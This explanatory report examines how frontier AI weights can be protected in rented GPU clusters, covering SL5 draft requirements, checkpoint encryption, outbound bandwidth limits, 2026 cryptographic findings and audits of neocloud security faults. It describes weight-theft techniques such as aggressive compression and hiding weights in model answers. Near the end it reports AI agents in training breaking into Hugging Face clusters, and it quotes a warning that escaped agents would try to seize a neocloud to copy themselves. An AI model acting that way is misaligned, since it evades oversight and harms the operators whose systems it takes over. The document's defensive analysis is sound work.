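Everything on the SL5 network, including offices, must be inside a "Red Zone" built to the applicable parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on rooms for the most sensitive classified information. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with no gaps around ducts, pipes or power lines and no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter and leave through mantraps, small spaces between two interlocking doors that prevent anyone from following an authorized person in. Sensors cover the perimeter and interior, and guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its protected material.

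Security agencies use the code name TEMPEST for side channels through radio emissions and power use, and for the defenses against them. The draft calls for radio shielding around the zone and separate equipment to smooth its power supply, so that nobody can read secrets from the power line. Racks in a weight enclave get a second shield, specified to weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, over a wide range of frequencies.

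Such shielding is an established practice in rooms for people and documents. A GPU hall needs far more electricity and cooling than those rooms, and each cable and coolant pipe must pass through the shield without weakening it. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the racks need the full specification or a weaker one would be enough.

#### Links between buildings

The draft requires cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone to run through hardened, alarmed conduit, whether or not the traffic is encrypted. The usual rule for classified rooms applies only to unencrypted traffic. Running such conduit is practical between neighboring buildings but hardly practical between cities.

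Longer links in the SL5 network rely on encryption. The draft requires traffic at each connection to pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different manufacturers, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one must still break the other. For example, if an attacker had a one-in-five chance of breaking each device and the chances were independent, the chance of breaking both would be one in 25. But the chances may not be independent, because two manufacturers can buy the same chip or use the same software library. Using two devices in a row also makes outages more likely, since the link stops when either one fails, and the draft does not settle how to handle backup equipment.

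### Why the work has to start years ahead

It is hard to add a continuous shielded enclosure to a hall full of running GPUs, because the shield has to surround the floor, the ceiling and every power and cooling line. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want builders to design the TEMPEST protection into the structure from the start. They would also consider outer fences and controlled areas when choosing and laying out the site.

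Chips take even longer to change. The security features the draft requires have to be in the design before the maker sends it for manufacturing, so AI companies have to ask for them early in the design process. A neocloud that buys finished GPUs a few months before a site opens cannot influence their design.

The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if a suitable building and suitable chips already exist. The decision about shielding therefore comes before the building is finished. For example, if the builders of Anthropic's Hawesville campus, due in late 2027, leave out the shielding, Anthropic may have to rebuild the halls or move its most sensitive training elsewhere.

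The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that AI companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of the draft's authors, reports that the group has begun building mock SL5 data centers with AI companies. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* mentions a planned publication called AI705, presumably a version of ICD 705 for AI sites.

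### Who would have to meet each requirement

Like RAND's lists, the draft mostly addresses a single "organization", as if it controlled everything. The table divides the work for a dedicated building that a neocloud leases from a landlord. This division is inferred from who controls what, and a contract could assign some rows to a different party.

| Requirement | Source | Who would have to meet it | Who else has to cooperate |
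|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that no other organization uses | RAND, SL3 | Neocloud | AI company, which pays for idle capacity |
| Two barriers on every path; guarding not left to the building's owner | RAND, SL3 | Neocloud or AI company | Landlord |
| No direct reading of the weights | RAND, SL3 | AI company | Neocloud, whose administrators might bypass the software |
| Critical firmware updates within seven days | RAND, SL3 | Neocloud | Chip maker, which writes the fixes |
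| Separate room with few, hardware-limited connections | RAND, SL4 | Neocloud | Landlord |
| Source-code audit of GPUs and network cards | RAND, SL4 | Chip maker | Neocloud, for code it has added |
| Confidential computing that withstands physical attack | RAND, SL4 | Chip maker | Neocloud, which has to buy the new chips |
| Isolated network with weight enclaves | Draft, SL5 | AI company | Neocloud, which gives up outside management |
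| ICD 705 walls, alarms and mantraps | Draft, SL5 | Landlord | Neocloud |
| Radio shielding and power conditioning | Draft, SL5 | Landlord | Neocloud |
| Shielded racks | Draft, SL5 | Neocloud | Chip maker, whose hardware has to stay cool inside |
| Hardened conduit between buildings | Draft, SL5 | Landlord | Owners of any land in between |
| Two encryptors from different makers | Draft, SL5 | AI company | Neocloud; government, for the strongest models |
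| Vetting beyond what private employers can do | Draft, SL5 | Government | AI company and neocloud |
| List of trusted hardware makers | RAND, SL5 | Government | Chip maker |

The landlord's responsibilities grow most between SL4 and SL5. At SL4, the landlord mainly has to provide a suitable room and let others guard it. At SL5, it has to construct the kind of building that usually holds government secrets before anyone else can start work. An ordinary data center lease does not require the landlord to do any of this.

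Some of the government's security measures have weaker private substitutes. A private company can buy encryptors that meet a civilian standard, while government contractors can get ones that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether civilian encryptors or private background checks are good enough, and they suggest that companies may need classified contracts or new laws to get adequate vetting.

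In the government system, an official accredits a secure room. Under the draft, the chief security officer or a site security manager does it, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives "meaningful security assurance". Renting makes the problem worse. If the neocloud's security manager signs the certificate, it comes from the company that profits from it. The AI company's own security chief has more reason to be strict, but may never have seen what is inside the walls. An outside inspector with access during construction would be better than either, but the draft doesn't require one.

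### Which hosting arrangements fail

The next table compares the four hosting arrangements with the requirements. "Possible" means the arrangement itself does not rule out the level, though the provider may still fall well short of it.

| Arrangement | SL3 | SL4 | Draft SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cluster | Fails if tenants share servers or storage devices | Fails | Fails |
| Dedicated cluster | Possible | Fails without a separate room; provider's staff are a problem | Fails if the provider manages machines from outside |
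| Dedicated building | Possible | Provider's staff are a problem | Fails if the provider manages machines from outside |
| Lab-run site | Possible | Possible | Possible if the landlord builds for it |

The hardest question at SL4 is whether the provider's staff may enter. RAND calls for a clear policy that third parties never get access to the weights or the protected setup. A neocloud's technicians work for a third party in the ordinary sense, so the policy, read literally, rules out every arrangement except the lab-run site. But RAND also suggests that a boutique cloud service could reach SL4, which would make little sense if no cloud employee could enter. The two statements are consistent if the AI company vets and supervises the provider's technicians as though they were its own, or if the provider delivers the room and then stays out. Either arrangement would be very different from how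 a neocloud normally works.

The SL5 draft has looser rules about people than the SL4 list. Outsiders such as vendors may enter a Red Zone if someone with the highest internal clearance escorts them the whole time. Its network rules are stricter, and a provider can't restart or reinstall servers from a central office because that would need an outside connection. The provider would have to have its operators work inside the SL5 network, in a room built to ICD 705, or give the job to the AI company.

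Sharing a building is less clearly a problem. A Red Zone can occupy part of a building, and the draft leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. It also does not yet specify how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression that several zones share. In a dedicated cluster, those systems also serve other tenants' halls, and the landlord's contractors maintain them. If a later version requires a whole building for each enclave, no dedicated cluster will meet SL5.

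### Training across several rented sites

AI companies rent capacity at different sites, often from different providers. Combining sites for one training run is attractive when no single site is big enough. The draft's SL5 requirements make this very difficult.

A common way to split a training run across sites is to give each site a full copy of the model and different training data. After each batch, the sites exchange gradients, which contain one number for each weight, indicating how to adjust it. At the same precision, the gradients are as large as the weights. A limit on outbound bandwidth that makes stealing the weights impractically slow therefore also makes the gradient exchange too slow for training.

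Under the draft, any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the limit must travel on encrypted disks. If a batch takes ten seconds, the sites would normally exchange gradients 8,640 times a day, but a daily courier would allow only one exchange. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule, or may need methods very different from today's.

They offer one speculative workaround, reinforcement learning with a daily exchange by disk. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and then learns from the results. In a variant that might suit rented sites even better, one site would update the weights while the others ran a day-old copy and sent back only their attempts. The attempts are text, which is far smaller than gradients, so they might fit under the limit. But each site would still hold the full weights and need its own enclave.

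*Unextractable Protocol Models*, by Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, describes a different approach, in which each participant in a training run holds only part of the model. The method keeps changing the parts so that those from different times don't fit together. This could make a theft from a single provider much less useful. But the draft's rules would block the large data exchanges that participants still need during training, and an OC5 attacker might have access to several sites at once.

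Even if the limit on transfers were relaxed, long-distance links might still be insecure. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can protect such a link against a top state attacker, even with several encryptors in series. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions*, part of the updated online text, still lists this doubt. The fiber between two rented sites usually crosses land and equipment that neither the AI company nor its providers control, so the link's security would depend almost entirely on the encryptors.

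An AI company that wants SL5 for a frontier training run should therefore keep the entire run at one site. It can't split the run across medium-sized contracts with several neoclouds, even if each provider meets every other requirement. The smaller sites could still run less dangerous models or experiments that don't need the weights, but any that connect to the SL5 network for this also need ICD 705 construction.

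## Checkpoints on provider-run storage and limits on outgoing data

A training run that stays at one site still repeatedly saves checkpoints of its weights to storage, which the provider runs in most rented clusters. Encryption can make those checkpoints useless to the people who run the storage. If a thief still obtains readable weights, a limit on outbound bandwidth can make sending them out slow.

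### The path of a checkpoint

In a common training setup, each model weight takes up 14 bytes: 2 for the copy the GPUs compute with, 4 for a more precise copy, and 4 each for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. For a model with a trillion weights, a checkpoint from which training can resume is therefore 14 terabytes. A thief who only wants to run the model needs 2 of those terabytes, the copy the GPUs compute with. On rented bare metal, the checkpoint typically travels as follows, although contracts differ.

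1. Each GPU holds a slice of the model in readable form. The AI company administers the operating system, and the provider controls the server's management controller and network processor.
2. The training software copies the slices into the server's main memory, and often onto a drive inside the server, so that the GPUs can carry on while the slower steps finish. The AI company still has the administrator rights here, but the provider's technicians can remove the drive.
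3. The slices cross the storage network, whose switches the provider runs. Unless the server encrypts the traffic, anyone who controls a switch can copy it.
4. A parallel file system, which spreads each file over many storage servers, takes in the slices from thousands of GPUs at once. The provider's storage administrators usually have full rights over it and hold the keys to its drives.
5. Software moves the checkpoints worth keeping to object storage, which is slower and cheaper. The provider or another cloud company administers it. The tenant writes the access rules, and a mistake in them can open the files to outsiders.
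6. The storage system takes snapshots and backups on a schedule that its administrators set. A checkpoint that a researcher deletes can survive in them for weeks.
7. Drives fail or wear out. A technician pulls them, and the provider destroys them, wipes them or returns them to the manufacturer.

A drive stolen from the parallel file system holds fragments of many checkpoints and probably no complete model. A storage administrator's login is far more useful than a stolen drive, because the file system reassembles the files for anyone with permission to read them. In steps 4 to 6, an attacker would therefore do better to recruit or impersonate an administrator than a technician.

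CoreWeave also runs its storage and security functions on the network processor in each server. An attacker who takes over a tenant's operating system therefore can't simply switch off CoreWeave's controls, but this design does not protect the tenant from CoreWeave itself.

### Who holds the keys

Storage systems commonly encrypt their drives with keys that the provider keeps. This requires no work from the tenant and protects data well when drives are lost or discarded. It does not stop the provider's own administrators from reading the data, because the system decrypts every file that an authorized account opens.

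With customer-managed keys, the tenant creates a master key in a key service. The storage system encrypts each file with a separate data key and keeps only a copy of that key that the service has encrypted with the master key. To read the file, the storage system has to send the encrypted key back to the service, which can log the request or refuse it. If the tenant withdraws the master key, every snapshot and backup under it becomes unreadable, including copies the tenant doesn't know about on drives it cannot search.

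But the storage servers still decrypt the files, so they hold working data keys in memory while the files are in use. An attacker with full control of those servers can read the files or copy the keys. If the provider also runs the key service, the tenant is relying on two of the provider's teams not to collude.

CoreWeave suggests that customers ask any provider, including CoreWeave, whether it supports customer-managed keys for stored weights, so some AI clouds probably don't offer them.

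The strongest option is for the tenant to encrypt each checkpoint slice on its own server before writing it, so that the storage system never receives readable data or a usable key. The tenant should do this on the server's main processor, because encrypting on the network processor would send readable weights through a computer that the provider programs.

| Who tries to read a stored checkpoint | Provider-held keys | Customer-managed keys | Tenant encrypts before writing |
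|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with a discarded drive | Stops them | Stops them | Stops them |
| Storage administrator | No protection | Leaves a trace in the key log, unless they control the storage servers | Stops them |
| Someone who finds an old backup and has the provider's help | No protection | Stops them once the tenant withdraws the key | Stops them |
| Government that orders the provider to hand over files | No protection | Depends on who runs the key service | Yields only encrypted files |
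| Someone who controls a running GPU server | No protection | No protection | No protection |

Encrypting a checkpoint before storing it probably takes little computing time. Server processors have built-in circuits for AES, the standard cipher, and a single core can typically encrypt at least a gigabyte per second. If 1,000 servers share a 14-terabyte checkpoint, each must encrypt 14 gigabytes. At that rate, one core per server would finish in at most 14 seconds, and the work can overlap with training. This is an estimate, and a real cluster could hit other bottlenecks, such as memory traffic.

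The operational problems are more serious. An AI company loses the training run if it loses the keys, so it needs backup keys, which someone can steal. The storage system can't compress encrypted files to save space. Administrators can still see how large the checkpoints are and how often they appear, which reveals roughly how big the model is. They could also replace a new checkpoint with an old one, so the company needs a signed record of which file is current.

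The bottom row of the table is the most difficult case. A server that writes encrypted checkpoints has to hold the key as well as the readable weights. Training restarts automatically after a crash, often with nobody watching, so a newly started server has to receive the key without a person typing it in. An attacker who can restart a server with altered software, for example through its management controller, might receive the key the same way.

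Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 hardware to keep data unreadable to every part of the server except the AI chip. The chip would decrypt incoming data internally and encrypt it again before sending it out. Nobody could then get a usable checkpoint from main memory, the network or storage. But security would still depend on the chip withstanding attacks by people who can open the machine.

### How long a theft would take

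An outbound bandwidth limit doesn't depend on knowing how the attacker got in. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. The limit doesn't stop data carried out on physical drives, and a single modern drive can hold 14 terabytes, so guards also need to search people and count disks.

The time to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. The 2 terabytes of weights are 16 trillion bits, which take 160 seconds to copy at 100 gigabits per second, a normal speed for a data center link. At 10 megabits per second, slower than most home connections, they take about 18.5 days. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes.

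| What leaves | Size | 100 Gbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Mbit/s | 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resumable checkpoint | 14 TB | 19 minutes | 31 hours | 130 days | 3.5 years |
| Weights only | 2 TB | 2 min 40 s | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 185 days |
| Weights, compressed 4 times | 500 GB | 40 seconds | 67 minutes | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| Weights, compressed 16 times | 125 GB | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |
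| Weights, compressed 160 times | 12.5 GB | 1 second | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

Companies routinely compress models fourfold to serve them more cheaply. A thief can compress a model further, because it doesn't have to run fast while compressed and the thief can spend time and money restoring it afterward. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model. They replaced groups of weights with the nearest entries in a learned codebook and did the same for the remaining errors. They then repaired the damage by training the reconstructed model on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the data in its original training.

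At 1.15 bits per weight, the repaired model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was only 1.6 percent lower than the original's. Brown and colleagues also gave random weights the same repair training, and that model did no better than guessing, so the repaired model's accuracy depended on the stolen weights. They describe the compression as 16-fold, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

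It is less clear how well this works on a frontier model. With far less repair training, a version with 7 billion weights scored 48.5 percent on MMLU at 1.52 bits per weight, compared with 34 percent for a leading standard method and 25 percent for guessing. The 160-fold figure is an extrapolation from how closely the compressed weights of Llama-3-70B matched the originals, and Brown and colleagues did not show a working model at that size. But they found that larger models were easier to compress by this measure, so a defender should plan for at least 16-fold compression and treat 160-fold as possible.

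Compression also raises the odds that a thief finishes before anyone notices. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, and the copying takes *T* days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1 percent and the limit is 1 megabit per second, copying the full 2 terabytes takes 185 days, and the thief has about a 16 percent chance of finishing. After 16-fold compression, the copying takes 12 days and the chance is 89 percent.

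For a 16-fold compressed copy to take a year to send out, outgoing data would have to be limited to about 32 kilobits per second, roughly the speed of a dial-up modem. That still allows 340 megabytes a day, enough for progress charts and written results but not much else.

The attacker has to compress the data before it leaves the boundary, so the SL5 draft's rule that only signed code may run in a weight enclave would help here too. In an ordinary rented cluster, someone who has taken over a GPU server can probably run any code they like, with plenty of computing power.

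### What a neocloud could enforce

A provider can set a rate limit in its firewall within minutes, but anyone with the right administrator login can remove it just as fast, so it mainly works against outsiders and careless tenants. Per-server limits in the network processors are harder for the tenant's own staff to change, but the combined limit across many servers can still be high. If 5,000 servers may each send 1 megabit per second, together they can send 5 gigabits per second, which is enough to copy out the bare weights in under an hour.

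A limit on outgoing data that would hold against a dishonest administrator has to be hardware at the point where all the cluster's traffic leaves, such as a port that physically can't run faster than the limit. Defeating it would require physical access to the device, and a lock, a seal and a camera can protect one device. Ideally, the AI company would own it. Every other route out of the cluster must pass through the device or have no connection to the outside. This includes the provider's management network, which a tenant might easily forget.

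This is all conventional equipment, and a neocloud could install it in a dedicated building without waiting for new chips. The difficulty is the amount of ordinary traffic that now crosses the boundary.

#### Checkpoints and backups

Suppose a run writes a 14-terabyte checkpoint every hour, an average of 31 gigabits per second. If the tenant's GPUs are inside the boundary but the parallel file system is outside, the limit on outgoing data has to allow at least that rate. An attacker could then send out the weights alone in about nine minutes. In a dedicated cluster, the provider may run one large storage system for the whole building. To make a limit worthwhile, the provider would have to give the tenant separate storage and put it inside the boundary with the GPUs.

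Off-site backups cause a milder version of the same problem. Because a full checkpoint is seven times as large as the weights, a link just fast enough to back up a checkpoint every week can carry the weights in a day. Daily backups need a link of 1.3 gigabits per second, which can carry the weights in under three and a half hours. The alternatives are to keep the backups in another room at the same site, where a fire could destroy everything, or to send encrypted drives by courier.

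Encrypted backups outside the boundary create another weakness, because an attacker who already has one needs to get only its key past the bandwidth limit. An AES-256 key is 256 bits long and would cross a 10-megabit-per-second link in 26 microseconds, so no practical limit could stop it. A company that relies on a bandwidth limit should therefore keep all its backups inside the boundary or keep their keys in hardware that never releases them.

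#### Monitoring

Security teams want to monitor what a cluster is doing, which requires sending data out of it. CoreWeave argues that logs and configuration records should reach customers' own security tools in real time. If 10,000 servers each sent a kilobyte of logs per second, the total would be 80 megabits per second, eight times the 10-megabit-per-second limit in the example. At that rate, a thief could send out a copy of the weights, compressed 16-fold and hidden in the stream, in about three and a half hours.

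The solution is to analyze the logs inside the boundary and send out only alerts. Security staff who want the details then have to go to the site or another protected room.

#### Other sites and outside users

A limit on outgoing data blocks gradient exchange between sites and also hinders sending a finished model to the clusters that will serve it. That transfer happens only once per model, so using an encrypted disk for it is inconvenient but manageable.

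Serving customers is harder still, because the model's outputs have to leave the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues note that a limit works only if the model is much larger than the data that legitimately crosses the boundary. A model with 20 billion weights is only 40 gigabytes and could be copied out in nine hours at 10 megabits per second, so a small but dangerous model needs other protection. For large models, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the intermediate reasoning from answers before they leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the outputs more tightly, since text compresses much better than weights do. It also describes having the most capable model only answer short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply outside the stricter limit.

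Brown and colleagues model a thief who hides pieces of the weights in the answers that fake customer accounts receive. They assume a text-only user receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. If a thief ran 10,000 such accounts and could use a tenth of the text for hidden data, they would get 30 megabytes a day. At that rate, even a copy of the weights compressed 16-fold would take over 11 years to steal. Images, audio and video make the theft much faster. A cluster used only for training sends no answers to customers, so its limit on outgoing data can be far lower.

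### What the 2026 cryptographic results change

All of this assumes that attackers can't break the encryption. Two kinds of cryptography protect a checkpoint. A symmetric cipher, usually AES, encrypts the data with a secret key. Public-key methods let two machines agree on such a key over an open link, and produce the digital signatures that machines use to check firmware, certificates and administrators' logins. In 2026, AI models found new attacks on both kinds, but only the attacks on public-key methods matter for a rented cluster today.

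#### The cipher for stored data

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that a Claude model had sped up the best attack on a weakened form of AES-128, with 7 rounds instead of 10, by a factor of 200 to 800. The faster attack still requires the victim to encrypt about 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choosing under one key, while a 14-terabyte checkpoint has fewer than 2^40 blocks. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) estimates that sending 2^105 blocks at a terabyte per second would take roughly 20 trillion years.

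According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), full AES has withstood every serious attack since it became a standard in 2001, including a lot of unpublished testing by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The version with 256-bit keys has 14 rounds, which gives it a wider security margin than versions with shorter keys. Properly encrypted checkpoints on a provider's drives are as safe as they were before the new results, as long as the keys are safe.

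#### Links, logins and firmware

The later discoveries matter for the keys. On December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should also withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they are withholding the methods.

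Nobody has said publicly which algorithms are affected, and specialists disagree about how much they can infer. The NSA asked operators to look for certain algorithms, including most elliptic curves, which many key exchanges and signatures rely on. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that the common 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified larger curves and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, added that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm per family, so an algorithm it doesn't recommend isn't necessarily insecure.

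Matthew Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, gave broader advice. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him as telling people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. The NSA still accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, which suggests that RSA is less vulnerable. An AI company has little to gain from waiting to see who is right, since the remedy is the same.

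In a rented cluster, data that crosses long links is the most exposed. An attacker who taps a fiber today can record an encrypted checkpoint and decrypt it later if someone breaks the method the two ends used to agree on a key. A model may still be worth stealing after a year or two, so the delay gives little protection. The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices in a row, but the second device does not help if both use the same weak elliptic curve. An attacker who could forge digital signatures might also pass off altered firmware as genuine or log in as one of the provider's administrators.

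The post-quantum standards look sound for now. In late November, Anthropic published a way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the new standards for key exchange and signatures. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations, and nobody has a quantum computer that could begin it. NIST (2026) remains confident in the standards. A panel of cryptographers expects the attack to improve, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) recommends using the highest security level an application can support and combining methods based on different mathematics.

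A tenant can address part of this without its provider. It can encrypt checkpoints before writing them, using AES-256 keys that it generates itself and never sends over a link protected only by the older methods. A weak link then exposes only encrypted files. The tenant can also load shared secret keys into its own link encryptors by hand, which avoids a public-key exchange.

A tenant can't replace the signature checks in the provider's switches, management controllers and network processors, which change on the schedule of the provider and the hardware makers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027. A June executive order gave US agencies until 2030 to change the key exchange in their most important systems and until 2031 to change the signatures. Eight companies publicly backed a faster move. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning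 Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. None is a neocloud. That proves little about what neoclouds are doing, but a tenant that wants its whole cluster migrated by mid-2027 should get the date into the contract.

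## What tests of live neoclouds found

A tenant can write an upgrade date into a contract, but the provider's engineers must do the work. Some of the best public evidence of how well neoclouds handle such work comes from SemiAnalysis, which rates GPU clouds and borrows clusters from providers to test. Between April and July 2026, its staff expanded their basic version checks into free security audits. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the results for 32 clusters from 25 providers, mostly without naming the providers.

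The testers started with the access of an ordinary customer. They compared the cluster's drivers, firmware and other software with the oldest versions that have no known serious flaws, and they checked what their account could see beyond its own machines. They also interviewed providers and customers about parts of the design that a tenant can't inspect. They relied on flaws that were already public, some of them for more than three years. To demonstrate the worst fault, they broke into a second account that the provider had set up for them. A real thief would be willing to attack other customers' accounts and might know unpublished flaws, so the tests probably missed a good deal.

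### Missing walls between tenants

The servers in a training cluster exchange data over a fast internal network, often Nvidia's InfiniBand, which a provider's customers commonly share. Partition keys are supposed to hide each customer's machines from the others. One provider had left a default key active, so the testers could list 532 machine names and endpoints from their own cluster, including those of other customers. They did not go further. The test seems to have taken place in November 2025, and the provider said it had fixed the keys by the end of that year. A related mistake at another provider let the testers see 80 machines from a cluster of four.

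In the previous round of ratings, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) also reported that many providers had handed over supposedly isolated clusters from which the testers could see far more than their own machines. It attributed this partly to Nvidia's poor documentation and a shortage of people who know InfiniBand well.

The provider with the 80 visible machines also held a single login key that gave it administrator rights, without a password, on every server in the testers' cluster. Anyone who copied that key could have taken over the cluster. The provider said it had handed over the machines before it finished commissioning them, so paying customers may get a more secure setup.

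A third provider gave customers a dashboard for monitoring their machines. The dashboard showed each customer only their own data, but the access key behind it could read every customer's logs and measurements. The customers included banks, telecom companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The data showed how busy each GPU was, how full each storage directory was, and what customers had named their projects. It didn't include model weights, but a thief could use it to work out which machines to target and roughly when a training run was about to end. The provider fixed the problem within a week.

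The most serious case involved Kubernetes, software that spreads jobs across many machines. The provider ran several customers' jobs on the same servers under shared Kubernetes controls, against the advice of the maker of its tool. The cluster's software was also more than two years out of date. Nanos and colleagues found three possible ways to run commands in another customer's account and got one working in an afternoon. The provider fixed the problem over a few months, mainly by upgrading the tool and following its instructions.

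The testers also found storage servers that didn't properly check who was opening a customer's files, and management controllers that tenants could reach over the network. They call a design bad if a single mistake exposes one customer to another. Such a design lacks the second independent layer that SL3 requires.

At several other providers, testers broke out of a container, a packaged program that shares its operating system with others, and gained administrator rights on the machine underneath. That machine was virtual, and this second layer still gave other customers some protection. The testers didn't try to break out of the virtual machine.

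### Slow patching

Nvidia fixed the container flaw in 2025, but later that year Nanos and colleagues exploited it at more than a dozen providers. It still worked at several in 2026.

Only a few of the neoclouds in the 2026 tests automatically monitored security bulletins. The others mostly patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer, which misses both the 21-day limit at SL2 and the seven-day limit for critical firmware at SL3. Attackers also read the bulletins, so they can have weeks to exploit a published flaw at a provider that patches monthly. Nvidia tells members of its embargo program about flaws before it publishes them, and Nanos and colleagues urge every neocloud to join.

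Testers also found outdated software outside neoclouds. Microsoft's Azure passed some of the version checks, but its Nvidia driver was too old in one of the environments they examined. In one comparison, which Azure passed, an unnamed lower-rated neocloud failed all four checks.

### Which attackers could use these faults

RAND didn't rate these particular faults, but its limits for each attacker class give a rough idea of who could exploit them. In the worst case, a tester broke into another account in an afternoon. An OC2 attacker has several weeks, so a lack of time or skill probably wouldn't stop one.

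An attacker would have to pay for GPU time, for which Nanos and colleagues used an example price of $3 per GPU-hour in 2025. At that price, an OC2 attacker with $10,000 could rent a server with eight GPUs for 17 days, or a cluster of four such servers for about four days, which would have been enough for any of the demonstrations above. An OC1 attacker with $1,000 could rent a single GPU for two weeks and might manage the container escape, since the flaw and its fix are public. Getting GPUs from the right provider may be harder than paying for them, because GPUs are scarce and CoreWeave rarely accepts short-term rentals.

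AI tools further reduce the skill a thief needs. After the leading closed models began refusing to help, the testers wrote most of their demonstrations by hand or with help from open-weight models, which a thief can also download. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and gained administrator rights on several Kubernetes clusters. Hugging Face isn't a neocloud, but many neoclouds also use Kubernetes. In a September post that appears in *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned that the next agents to escape control would try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves.

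A shared cluster with any of the more serious faults therefore fails both SL2 and SL3, because it can't be trusted to stop an OC2 attacker. Visible machine names are less serious. They don't give access to the weights, but they help an attacker map the cluster, and the same mistake in the keys may let the attacker do more than look. An OC2 attacker would first have to steal the administrator key, perhaps by tricking an employee, but a dishonest employee, whom RAND would count as OC3, may already have it.

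CoreWeave's shared clusters, however, met all of SemiAnalysis's criteria in 2025. Nanos and colleagues reported that CoreWeave restarts each machine from a clean copy before another customer gets it. But meeting those criteria is far from proof that a cluster reaches SL3.

### What remains when a lab has the cluster to itself

SemiAnalysis mostly tests a product that frontier labs don't buy. It rates managed clusters, in which the provider sets up the software, and Nanos and colleagues describe their ideal reader as a startup founder who has never managed a fleet of machines. They moved Fluidstack, which was supplying clusters to leading AI labs in 2025, into a category called "Unavailable". In the previous round, SemiAnalysis used that label for providers that had nothing it could test, for example because they had sold out.

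According to Nanos and colleagues, frontier labs rent bare-metal servers, insist on zero-trust policies (which check every request, even from inside the network) and generally limit the neocloud operator to read-only access. They make this claim in one sentence, without naming a lab or quoting a contract. But SemiAnalysis has interviewed more than 200 neocloud users, and the claim fits CoreWeave's offerings, which include bare metal without job-scheduling software.

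Read-only access stops an administrator from changing the lab's software, but it doesn't necessarily protect the weights, because a thief only has to read them. Access to temperatures and error counts poses little danger, but an operator that can read a storage volume containing unencrypted checkpoints can copy the model. A read-only account also doesn't limit the provider's management controllers and network processors.

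The next table gives the weakest attacker who could probably exploit each kind of fault, and what happens to the fault when other tenants leave. Both are inferences from the test results and from who controls what.

| Fault | Weakest likely attacker | In a dedicated cluster | In a dedicated building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers or shared Kubernetes as the only wall between tenants | OC2, perhaps OC1 | Gone | Gone |
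| Poor separation on the internal network | OC2 | Gone only if the network is physically separate | Remains between the lab's own teams |
| Storage that doesn't check who is reading | OC2 | Remains if the storage serves the whole building | Remains between the lab's own teams |
| Management controllers that tenants can reach | OC2 | Remains if the management network serves the whole building | Remains for anyone who breaks into one of the lab's servers |
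| Dashboard key that reads every tenant's data | OC2 | Remains if the provider monitors its tenants together | Remains if the provider monitors its sites together |
| Out-of-date software | OC2 | Remains in whatever the provider maintains | Remains in whatever the provider maintains |
| Provider key to every server | OC2 if stolen, OC3 as an insider | Gone if the lab installs its own system without the key | Gone if the lab installs its own system without the key |

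Moving to bare metal removes the worst fault the tests found, because nobody else's jobs run on the lab's servers. A lab that installs its own operating system can also patch it as fast as it likes. But the lab still depends on the provider to patch the switches, the management systems and any storage the provider runs, and the tests suggest that many providers are slow to do this.

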